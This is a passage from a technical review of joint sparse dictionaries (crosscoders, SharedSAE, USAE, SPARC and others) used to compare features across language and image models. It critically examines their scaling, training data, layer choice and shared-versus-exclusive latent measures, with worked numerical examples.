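The median activation lengths of those four models differ by three orders of magnitude, with Gemma-3 at the extreme. This matters because SharedSAE, the joint dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, chooses its latents by combining codes from all four models. Each model's own encoder produces a code for a token, and SharedSAE adds the four codes together and lets the latents with the highest totals fire.

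Suppose two models share two latents, and only the latent with the larger total strength may fire. The first model, which has long activations, gives the latents strengths of 300 and 200, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 300.1 and 200.9, so the first latent fires, and no code of similar size from the second model could change that. If we divide each model's code by its own length before adding, the first model contributes 0.83 and 0.55 and the second contributes 0.11 and 0.99. The totals become 0.94 and 1.55, so the second latent fires instead.

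When Ognev and colleagues added the raw codes in the real dictionary, Gemma-3 contributed 93 percent of the sum. Rescaling each model's activations by a constant overcorrected, reducing Gemma-3's share to 7 percent while Llama's was 40 percent. Dividing each code by its length at every token gave each model a share of about a quarter.

The imbalance would be easy to overlook without checking each model separately, because correcting it left the training loss unchanged and hardly moved average reconstruction. On average, the dictionary reached 91.9 percent of the explained variance of separate SAEs with raw votes and 93.0 percent with equal ones. But with raw votes, Gemma-3 reached nearly 96 percent of its own SAE's score, while the other three models reached only 90 to 92 percent. Ognev and colleagues also trained an ordinary crosscoder on the four models. It explained 68 to 69 percent of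 the variance in three of them but 23 percent in Gemma-3, and the difference in scale is a likely cause.

Pairs of models need simpler treatment. Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant that brings their median length to the square root of the two models' average width. GPT-OSS-20B has a width of 2,880 and DeepSeek's model 4,096, which gives a target of about 59. They use the median because a few activations are very large. In Qwen, some were ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. Because the loss squares errors, missing one of these entirely adds as much to the loss as missing a hundred ordinary activations. They therefore leave any activation more than twice the median length out of the loss. This keeps very large activations from dominating the training, but the dictionary then isn't trained to describe whatever they represent.

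### The training text

A crosscoder can learn a latent only for something that occurs in its training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts of general web pages and conversations between users and chatbots. The web pages cover far more subjects, but the conversations contain behaviour that web pages rarely elicit, such as a model declining a request or saying which company made it. Two of the latents they found in GPT-OSS-20B concern those behaviours. They didn't train the same crosscoder on each half separately, so we don't know whether web text alone would have been enough to find them.

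Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on English educational web pages and later tested it on Wikipedia. They let each model pick its own latents and measured how closely a latent's strength in one model tracks its strength in another. The median correlation was 0.79 on text like the training pages and 0.72 on Wikipedia. They take this to show that the agreement comes from the models and not from the training text. The result supports this for well-edited English, which both collections contain, but it doesn't show which latents a dictionary would have learned from conversations, code or other languages.

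The amount of text matters too. Ognev and colleagues trained on 3.9 million aligned positions and reused them many times, while Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million. If a model represents some property at one token in a million, the smaller collection contains about 4 examples and the larger about 100. Many of the features an auditor cares about may be this rare in ordinary text.

### Which layer belongs with which

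Two unrelated models may have different numbers of layers, and there is no rule for deciding which layers correspond. Most researchers match layers by relative depth. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of DeepSeek's model, both near the middle. Ognev and colleagues took layers about 85 percent of the way through each model, a fixed depth that they did not tune.

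They tried the middle layers in an earlier set-up. When they decoded one model's code with another model's decoder, this explained 65 percent of the second model's variance for middle layers and 60 percent for late ones. When each model used its own code, the dictionary came equally close to separate SAEs at both depths, at about 94 percent. So the models' late layers were no harder to describe, but they had somewhat less in common. One possible reason is that late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies.

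Researchers studying a particular property can choose the layer by experiment. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained to follow human preferences, uses linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. It takes the layer where the probes work best and averages its activations with those of the two neighbouring layers. This method is less suited to finding unknown differences, because the property must be chosen before a probe can be trained.

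Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so they didn't have to choose a single layer. Each latent therefore has 30 decoder vectors, whose lengths show which layers of which models the latent plays a part in. There were too many latents to read each one's list of lengths, so the team summarised the lengths with nonnegative matrix factorisation.

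The method starts from a table $N$ with one row per latent and 30 columns of decoder lengths. It looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to $N$:

$$N \approx WH$$

With four components, $H$ has four rows of 30 numbers. Each row is a pattern, such as "long in the early layers of all three models, short everywhere else". $W$ has one row per latent and four columns, which give the amount of each pattern in that latent. None of the numbers may be negative, so the patterns add up without cancelling one another. This usually makes them easy to read as parts of a whole.

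One of the four patterns covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow.

This result is interesting, but Lindsey and colleagues call the analysis very preliminary, and they don't give the sizes of the models. The factorisation returns as many patterns as the researcher requests, and they describe the outcome for four. The split also doesn't show that the smallest model has features of its own, because the same four patterns could appear if the larger models had all of its features and more. In that case, the method could write a latent with long decoder vectors in the middle layers of all three models as the sum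 of the two middle patterns, while a latent found only in the larger models would need just one of them. Examining the latents would settle the matter, but Lindsey and colleagues had not yet done so.

### Checkpoints of a single model

Models of different sizes also differ in width and depth, so it is hard to tell what size alone does. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training, allow a cleaner comparison. An early checkpoint has learned much less than a late one but has the same tokens, layers and width. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They used the middle layer, the L1 penalty, 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens resembling each model's own training data.

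Bayazit and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the octopi have". Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They selected checkpoints around such jumps, and around points where the activations changed sharply.

The relative decoder norm can tell them whether a latent contributes to the reconstruction of a checkpoint, but not whether the checkpoint uses it for grammar. For this they measure what happens when they remove the latent. First they define an error score, which is higher the more the model prefers the wrong word:

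$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{correct word})$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the value of $m$ with the latent set to zero, minus its value with the latent left in place. A positive effect means the latent was helping. Computing this separately for thousands of latents would be slow, so they estimate all the effects together from gradients, which show how $m$ responds to small changes in each latent. The relative indirect effect then compares two checkpoints in the same way as the relative decoder norm:

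$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

Suppose removing a latent raises $m$ by 0.2 at the first checkpoint and by 0.6 at the second. Its relative indirect effect is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, even if its two decoder vectors are equally long, which makes its relative decoder norm 0.5. The second checkpoint uses the latent more. With three checkpoints, each latent has three shares that add up to 1.

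To check the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each type of sentence, one at a time, and compared how much each removal changed the two checkpoints' predictions. The measure ranked the latents almost as these removals did, with an average correlation of 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo. This is unsurprising, since it estimates what the removals test. The relative decoder norm had average correlations of 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo, so it is a fair guide to causal importance on average. But it can be a bad guide in particular cases, with a correlation of only 0.32 for one type of sentence and the two earliest Pythia checkpoints.

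The early checkpoints relied largely on latents for word fragments, such as one for the ending "-ists" that was important mainly after 1 and 4 billion tokens. Later checkpoints relied instead on latents for whole grammatical classes. A latent for prepositions had 99 percent of its effect at Pythia's last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens. Accuracy had barely changed since the 4 billionth token, so a benchmark would not have shown this shift. In BLOOM, some latents for a single language were replaced by latents that fired across several, including one for relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Finding this required training text in more languages than English.

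The measure discards signs, so a latent that helps one checkpoint and harms another by the same amount gets 0.5, as does one that helps both equally. It also depends on the crosscoder's decoder vectors. If the L1 penalty has shrunk a latent's vector to zero at one checkpoint, the latent can have no effect there, and the measure will confirm a difference that the penalty created. The method also needs a task with known right and wrong answers, so an auditor could use it to date the arrival of a known skill but not to find an unknown one.

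*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes a similar use for models that learn one task after another. Following a latent's decoder vector from model to model could show how learning a new task alters features that earlier tasks relied on.

### How large a size gap has anyone tried?

Auditors would gain most from joint dictionaries if they could study a feature in a small, cheap model and then find it in a far larger one. The experiments so far say little about this, because nearly all of them join models of similar size:

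| Joint dictionary | Parameters of the models | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | About 1 billion, at several checkpoints | 1 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, first pair | 8 billion and 8 billion | 1 |
| Ognev and colleagues | Four models, 1 to 1.7 billion | 1.7 |
| Ognev and colleagues, with models added later | 1 to 2 billion | 2 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, second pair | 20 billion and 8 billion | 2.5 |
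| Lindsey and colleagues | Three increasing sizes | Not published |

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) comes closer to the case that auditors need. It studies a training method in which a student model writes text and learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions on it. Its crosscoders represent the student before and after this training, and the teacher, in a shared dictionary of 32,768 latents. Teachers are often larger than their students, but the experiments examine the effects of distillation and don't vary size systematically.

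Other work covers a wide range of model sizes without training a joint dictionary across models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports crosscoders for Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but each crosscoder covers the layers of only one model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares a model of 124 million parameters with models of 7 and 8 billion, which are up to 64 times larger. These models generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Each model has its own SAEs, and because the models' widths differ, the paper compares latents by converting their decoder vectors into scores over the vocabulary. Since this method matches latents after training, it is subject to the instability of separately trained dictionaries.

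Results from similar models may not carry over to models of very different sizes. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained separate dictionaries on models of different sizes and counted the interpretable latents in each. It found 433 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters. The counts depend on the training settings and come from two model families, so the exact ratio means little. But if the counts are roughly right, a one-to-one pairing could match at most about 3 percent of the larger model's interpretable latents to those in the smaller one.

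## What makes a feature shared

Once tokens, layers and scales are aligned, a researcher can train a joint dictionary on almost any group of language models, and many of its latents will have long decoder vectors in all of them. Long decoder vectors alone don't show that the models represent the same features. A latent might be "shared" in any of five senses, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to satisfy.

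| Test | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The latent helps to reconstruct both models' activations |
| Selection | Each model's activations, encoded alone, make the latent fire on the same tokens |
| Strength | The latent fires strongly in one model where it fires strongly in the other |
| Description | One written label predicts where the latent fires in both models |
| Effect | Adding or removing the latent changes both models' output in the same way |

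A latent can pass the easier tests and fail the harder ones. For example, a latent may fire on the names of months in two models, at matching strengths, but only one of the models may use it to predict that a year comes next. This difference is a problem for an auditor who wants to suppress something in a new model by steering, but not for one who only wants to detect it.

### Why a crosscoder passes the reconstruction test

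A crosscoder passes the reconstruction test almost automatically, because both of its decoders receive the same code. Suppose model A represents sarcasm and model B doesn't. The encoder can compute a sarcasm latent from A's activations alone. Sarcastic passages also contain more exclamation marks and quoted phrases than other text, and B does represent those. B's activations therefore differ slightly on average when the latent fires, and a decoder vector that adds this difference lowers B's reconstruction error.

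Let $f$ be the latent's strength and $r^B$ the part of B's activation that the other latents leave unexplained. With everything else held fixed and no penalty on length, the best decoder vector for B is

$$d^B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\, r^B]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. This vector is zero only if $f\,r^B$ averages to exactly zero in every dimension, which practically never happens with real text. If the vector is long enough, the relative decoder norm will label the latent shared, even though B has no representation of sarcasm. An L1 penalty can remove such vectors, but it can also remove vectors for features that B does represent.

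### Shared latents that point in unrelated directions

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports a case where the label "shared" looked wrong for a different reason. The researchers trained two five-layer models from scratch, an ordinary (dense) transformer and a mixture-of-experts model that uses the same number of parameters per token. Both models learned from about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer. Many latents counted as shared by their decoder lengths, but each latent's two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. The researchers concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially.

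Independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, as McCann's copies of one small model showed, so the near-zero cosines don't support this conclusion. Suppose model B were model A with every activation rotated by the same random matrix $R$. The two models would share every feature, but an ideal crosscoder would give each latent the vectors $d^A$ and $d^B = d^A R$, which have the same length but unrelated directions. Near-zero cosines should therefore appear whether independently trained models share most of their features or hardly any.

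The crosscoder may still have overestimated sharing, because it would have labelled many latents shared whether or not they really were. Cosine similarity can't settle whether it did here, though it might for a finetuned model and its base.

*Steering Without Breaking* makes the same assumption. It directly compares SAE decoder directions from two models of width 768, on the grounds that both models use the GPT-2 architecture and the SAEs come from corresponding layers. The paper's other method, which compares features through their vocabulary scores, avoids the problem, and researchers could also use it for models of equal width.

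To correct the supposed overestimate, the mixture-of-experts researchers reserved some latents as shared and forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken also tried this with 10 percent of their dictionary. Tying the vectors makes sense if a feature points the same way in both models, but a tied latent can't describe the feature on its own if the models' coordinates are unrelated.

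A tied latent can represent a feature whose direction differs between the two models if an untied latent fires with it. Suppose the feature has direction $u$ in the dense model and $v$ in the mixture-of-experts model. Let the tied latent add $s = (u+v)/2$ to both reconstructions, and let the untied latent add $t = (u-v)/2$ to the first and $-t$ to the second. Together they give the dense model $s + t = u$ and the other model $s - t = v$. The untied latent then has equal lengths in both models and a cosine of −1. The researchers did find untied latents with cosines near −1 in their tied crosscoder, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space would almost never be opposite. This algebra is one possible explanation, but they didn't test it. If it is right, the tied design turned single shared features into pairs of latents.

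The best crosscoder in the study combined tied latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87 percent of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 labelled exclusive to the dense model and 910 labelled exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The shared count includes the tied latents, which are shared by design. The standard for exclusivity was loose. The researchers used the maximum formula with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, so a latent counts as exclusive if its shorter decoder vector is less than 60 percent as long as the longer one, whereas Minder and colleagues required 20 percent or less. The relative decoder norms also did not fall into three clear groups, so moving the cut-offs would change all three counts. The claim that the mixture-of-experts model learned fewer features of its own is therefore weak.

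The latents' firing rates are also puzzling. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. Here, latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model did fire more often than shared ones, but latents exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

Decoder directions can still provide evidence about unrelated models if we compare the relations between latents within each model. If two latents lie close together in A, their counterparts should lie close together in B, and rotating either model's space doesn't change these distances. Ognev and colleagues ran this comparison on SharedSAE, their joint dictionary for four language models, and found real but modest agreement. For the latents that all four models use, the distances between latents in one model had a correlation of 0.31 with the distances in another, against 0.00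 when they shuffled the pairing.

### Giving each model its own encoder

The selection test requires a separate code from each model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) built a joint dictionary with this property, called USAE, for the image models DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At every training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. Training therefore penalizes an encoder whose codes are useful only for its own model.

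Thasarathan and colleagues measured sharing by firing entropy and co-fire proportion. Firing entropy is highest when a latent fires equally often in all three models, and more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents reached the maximum. But a latent can fire equally often in each model while firing on different image patches. The co-fire proportion is the share of a latent's firings in one model that also occur in the other two. It averaged 27 percent for DinoV2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP, so when a latent fired in one model, it was usually inactive in at least one of the others. For the hundred or so latents that contributed most to reconstruction, the proportion was 50 to 80 percent.

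They also found that latents that co-fire more often tend to matter more for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63, and took this as a sign that the most important concepts are the most universal. Part of that correlation probably arises because a latent that fires often has more chances to co-fire and also contributes more to the average reconstruction.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) replaced USAE's random choice with a joint one in *SPARC*. Every model encodes its own activation, the method adds up the codes, and the latents with the highest totals fire in all models, though how strongly they fire is specific to each model. A second part of the loss, cross-reconstruction, trains each model's code to reconstruct the activations of the others. They trained SPARC on DINO, an image model, and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

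To check whether a latent means the same thing in each model, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 examples on which it fired most strongly in one model, collected the human-written labels of those pictures, and did the same for the other models. They then scored the overlap between the label counts, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. They also switched off each part of the method in turn:

| How the models choose latents | Cross-reconstruction | Overlap of labels |
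|---|---|---|
| Together | Yes | 0.80 |
| Together | No | 0.73 |
| Separately | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separately | No | 0.17 |

USAE scored 0.22. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues credit both parts of SPARC for the gain, but nearly all of it comes from joint selection, which raises this score whether or not the models agree. Suppose a latent is jointly selected on only 60 examples. Each model's top 50 must come from those 60, so any two lists share at least 40 examples, and their labels will be similar. The score doesn't show what would have been selected for SPARC's image model without the caption model's influence.

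### SharedSAE: four language models and one dictionary

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that the models can choose latents together or alone. It has 32,768 latents, of which 128 fire on each token, and a separate encoder and decoder for each of its four models. During training, the set of active latents $I$ comes from one of two rules, each used half the time:

$$I = \begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m a_m/\|a_m\|\right) & \text{all models choose together}\\[4pt] \mathrm{TopK}(a_u) & \text{one random model } u \text{ chooses for all}\end{cases}$$

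Here $a_m$ is the code from model $m$'s encoder, divided by its length so that each model has equal influence on which latents are chosen. All four models then use the chosen latents, each with its own activation strengths. As in SPARC, the loss adds each model's error in reconstructing its own activations to its error in reconstructing the other models' activations, after a rescaling that corrects for the models' different activation lengths.

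The second rule matters because an auditor will usually want to run one model without the other three. In a smaller trial without that rule, the latents selected using Gemma-3 alone explained only 16 percent of its variance, compared with 73 percent with the rule.

Ognev and colleagues trained USAE, SPARC and an ordinary crosscoder on the same text, with the same dictionary size, along with a separate SAE for each model:

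| Dictionary | Variance explained, models choosing together | Variance explained, each model choosing alone | Latents all four choose, of 128 | Correlation of strengths, each model choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.43, after matching |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 59 | 0.79 |
| USAE | – | 0.760 | 50 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 49 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – | – |

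Sharing a dictionary reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. It also had little effect on next-token prediction when Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the reconstructed ones. On a scale where 1 means predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0 means they are no better than with the average activation, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963. The crosscoder's average was low, again largely because of Gemma-3.

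In the selection test, 128 latents were selected separately for each model, and about 59 of them were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These common latents carry most of the information. They alone explained 72.5 percent of the variance, compared with 74.6 percent for an equal number of each model's own strongest latents. Still, more than half of the latents selected for each model were outside the common set. Ognev and colleagues also measured how evenly the four models use a latent, where 4 means equally often. The result was 3.88, not far above the score of about 3.65 for shuffled latents.

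Selecting features jointly across models can inflate a dictionary's score on the strength test. When features were selected using all models together, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. It fell to zero for SPARC and 0.79 for SharedSAE when features were selected separately for each model.

The overall median of zero understates how well SPARC's latents agree across models. Gemma-3 used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, and in the pairs that include Gemma-3 the median correlation was between 0.74 and 0.77. The other pairs used many more latents, most of which rarely fired and didn't agree, and these dominate the overall median. The comparison also favours SharedSAE because of how long each dictionary was trained. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE until it stopped improving, but they measured individual latents in a SPARC dictionary trained for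 8 passes through the data and a USAE trained for 32, although they had versions of both trained for 64.

### Descriptions and effects

For the description test, Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model write a label for each. An automatic scoring system called FADE then rated the labels on each model. Only 10.6 percent of latent-model pairs had a clear label, defined as a clarity score of at least 0.9. The share was no higher for the separate SAEs, at between 4 and 10 percent. When a label was clear in at least one model, its clarity across all four models averaged 0.85. Clear labels therefore tend to carry over between models, but most latents don't have one.

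In a second experiment, Ognev and colleagues gave each of 90 latents four labels, each based on the strongest examples from a different model, and then compared the labels. For 88 of the 90, all four labels described the same concept. However, they had picked most of the latents because they were widely used and their activation strengths already correlated across models, so the result applies to the best part of the dictionary.

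The agreement weakens on the effect test. Ognev and colleagues gave each labelled latent two functional scores in each model, one for its relation to the input and one for its relation to the output. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48, so one model's score predicts only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that a latent does the same thing in every model, because two latents can both clearly affect the output while promoting different words.

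In a more direct experiment, Ognev and colleagues compared the tokens that each latent promotes in different models. They added the latent's decoder vector to each model's activations, at four times its typical strong activation, and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The 0.19 figure understates the agreement, since a latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen3. But some latents, especially those for word fragments, produced incoherent lists in every model.

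They also steered all four models with 12 labelled latents and had language models judge the text without being told which latent was in use. At the strength of one strong natural activation, steering raised the share of texts containing the target concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Random latents changed that share by at most 4 points. Latents for geology and for writing in capitals worked in all four models at twice that strength. Latents that detect month names or citation years did not work at any strength in any model, so a latent of this kind can pass every test up to description and still be useless for steering.

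Whole codes transfer better than single latents. Ognev and colleagues encoded a token with one model, decoded it with a second model's decoder, and put the output into the second model. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the second model's predictions scored 0.94 on average, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 with its own code. One model's latents evidently contain most of what another model needs to predict the next word, but this doesn't show whether any particular latent has the same role in both.

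### How much of the agreement comes from training?

Some of these measures favor SharedSAE because its training directly encourages the same latents to activate at compatible strengths across models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they credit to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. When Ognev's team removed the cross-reconstruction loss in a smaller trial, the correlation of strengths fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's self-reconstruction hardly changed. So each model has many possible dictionaries of about equal quality, and the extra loss selects one in which latents match across models. The existence of such a dictionary is a real finding about the models, but the correlation is high partly because of the loss.

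Ognev and colleagues reply that training never optimised the meaning of the latents, which they call the final goal. This is true, but it is a weaker defence than it seems, because labels come from the passages on which a latent fires. If training makes a latent fire on the same passages in four models, its descriptions in those models will be similar.

They also point to a test that they think avoids the objection, which is adding a new model to a finished dictionary. They freeze the original encoders, decoders and latents, and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. Half the time the original models' encoders select the latents, and half the time the new encoder selects them alone. They held out each of the four models in turn and added it later. The latents selected by the added model's own encoder explained on average 98 percent as much variance as a separate SAE did, and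 their activation strengths correlated with those of the other models as well as if the model had been included from the start.

Attachment also worked for models less like the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a form of attention that needs less compute, reached 97 percent of its separate SAE's performance. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from a different company, and the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B both slightly exceeded theirs. Fitting a linear map from the new model's activations into Qwen3's and using Qwen3's encoder did much worse, at about 70 percent.

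These results are the best evidence for SharedSAE, because the latents and their labels were fixed before the new model arrived. An arbitrary dictionary that suited only the original four would not have fitted a fifth so well. The objection doesn't disappear, though. The new encoder learns from the original models' choices, so its agreement with them is again partly trained. What attachment establishes is that a simple encoder can read most of the old latents from a new model's activations, on text it wasn't trained on. (The converse claim, that some latents belong to one model only, fared badly in the same study, since most of those latents lost that status in a larger sample of text.)

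### One decoder for every model

In SharedSAE and its predecessors, the models share a list of latents, but each latent has a different direction in every model. Two newer designs are meant to share the directions too, which requires bringing the models into a common space.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each language model a pair of trained adapters that map its activations into a common space and back. A single SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, then encodes activations from all the models, with no label for which model each came from. For each pair of models, the paper divides the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The result was between 0.59 and 0.61, or about 24 of 32 active latents in common. OLMo, which was added after the SAE was trained, scored the same. Using one decoder vector for all models is reasonable here because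 the adapters have already mapped each model's arbitrary coordinates into the common space.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) give each latent a gate between 0 and 1 that divides its strength between a shared decoder and a private decoder for each model. If a latent has a strength of 2 and a gate of 0.9, the shared decoder receives 1.8 and the private one 0.2. One encoder serves all the models, and the loss directly rewards codes that overlap across models. The shared decoder alone explained 54 percent of the variance in ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. Adding the private decoders raised this to 60 percent, while separate SAEs explained 71 percent.

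Zhu and Luo compare their 54 percent with SPARC's 41 and USAE's 20, but the figures measure different things. The SPARC and USAE figures measure how well one model's code reconstructs another model, while the gated dictionary reconstructs each model from its own code. Zhu and Luo's random projection into a common space also doesn't align the models, as they note, so a large shared decoder could in principle hold separate entries for each model. The overlap term in the loss discourages this.

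Their retrieval experiment is a better test. Zhu and Luo took the shared part of one model's representation of a picture and used it to search for the same picture among another model's representations of 50,000 pictures. This worked up to a hundred times better than chance, but the absolute success rates were low. With a single guess, chance is 1 in 50,000, so even a hundredfold improvement would find the right picture only once in 500 attempts.

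Zhu and Luo also attached CLIP's image encoder through a trained linear adapter, keeping the shared dictionary frozen. The shared decoder explained about half of CLIP's variance, and adding a private decoder raised this to 83 percent. They tested only image models and left open whether the method works for language.

### Similar representations, different answers

Models that represent the same things may still reason differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between two models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They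 conclude that models encode a question similarly and then work out their answers differently.

The size of this drop is uncertain because Usama and Chang report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere in the study, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. SharedSAE also reads late layers, and there one model's latents supported another model's predictions almost as well as that model's own latents did. But that result is for ordinary web text, and reasoning problems may differ.

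Their other evidence bears more directly on the effect test. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct also worked on other models, with 66 percent accuracy, though always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 percent. When Usama and Chang removed the corresponding directions from the activations, only 1.5 percent of answers changed, or 5.5 percent on problems that most models could solve. Information can therefore be readable across models and have almost no effect on their answers. For example, a sign that a question is hard may help predict failure without being used to produce the answer.

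Pairs of models were more similar on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on questions they answered the same way (0.906). They were also more similar on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved, except in mathematics, where they were less similar.

As a control, Usama and Chang ran the comparison on untrained models with random weights and found a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Some similarity evidently comes from passing the same text through similar architectures. Researchers could apply the same control to joint dictionaries by attaching an untrained network to a frozen SharedSAE, which would show how much of the dictionary's agreement arises in this way.

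## Exclusive features created by the sparsity penalty

If a latent's decoder vector has zero length in one model, the crosscoder doesn't use the latent to reconstruct that model's activations. An auditor wants to know whether the model lacks the feature, which is a stronger claim. A latent is genuinely exclusive to a chat model if the base model's activations don't contain the feature on the tokens where the latent fires. Such a latent should have a base vector of almost zero length, since a longer one would mostly add error. But an L1 crosscoder can also produce a zero-length vector for a feature that both models represent. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. Both follow from the L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly a latent fires and with the sum of its decoder lengths.

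### Complete shrinkage

Researchers already knew that the L1 penalty distorts ordinary SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe the distortion as a systematic underestimation of how strongly features are active, and they introduced the Gated SAE to correct it. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) attributes part of the gap between activations and their reconstructions to the same effect. In an SAE trained on a single model, this shrinkage makes the reconstruction too weak but the latent usually remains, whereas in a crosscoder it can remove a latent from one model and leave it in the other.

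A small calculation shows how. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and on those tokens the feature adds an amount $b$ to a model's activation along one direction. Let $d$ be the length of the decoder vector, which points in that direction, and let the penalty constant $\lambda$ be 0.6. Training then minimises

$$(b-d)^2 + 0.6\,d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = b - 0.3$, or $d = 0$ if $b$ is less than 0.3. The penalty adds the two models' decoder lengths, so we can calculate each one separately. If the feature contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, the decoder lengths are 1.7 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, the same as if the base model lacked the feature entirely. Keeping the base vector at its correct length of 0.25 would have reduced the squared error by 0.0625 but raised the penalty by 0.15.

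This calculation depends on the size of the latent's contribution, not on how often the latent fires, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where it fires. Finetuning can therefore make a latent appear exclusive to the finetuned model by amplifying a feature that the base model represents weakly, without creating a new one.

### Latent decoupling

The L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents that always fire together. Decoupling can also happen when the two models represent the same feature on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, with a contribution of 1. In a sample of text, the feature is present in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 10.

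The most informative dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens, one exclusive to the chat model for the 20, and one exclusive to the base model for the 10. But the activations can be reconstructed just as well with two latents, one exclusive to the chat model that fires on 120 tokens and one exclusive to the base model that fires on 110.

| Solution | L1 penalty, leaving out $\lambda$ | Number of firings |
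|---|---|---|
| Three latents | (100 × 2) + 20 + 10 = 230 | 130 |
| Two latents | 120 + 110 = 230 | 230 |

The L1 penalty does not favour the three-latent solution over the two-latent one, and the two-latent solution leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. The two-latent solution also misleads the auditor, because one of its latents appears exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the same feature on 100 of that latent's 120 tokens. BatchTopK limits the number of firings, so it favours the three-latent solution as long as the dictionary has room for the extra entry.

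Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They compared the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired strongly on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. These pairs look more like a direction that the two models use in different contexts than a single feature split by the penalty.

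The 109 pairs involve only about 3 percent of the 3,176 latents labelled exclusive to the chat model. However, several base latents can together reconstruct a feature that has no single matching latent in the base model, and a search for pairs would miss those cases.

### Latent scaling

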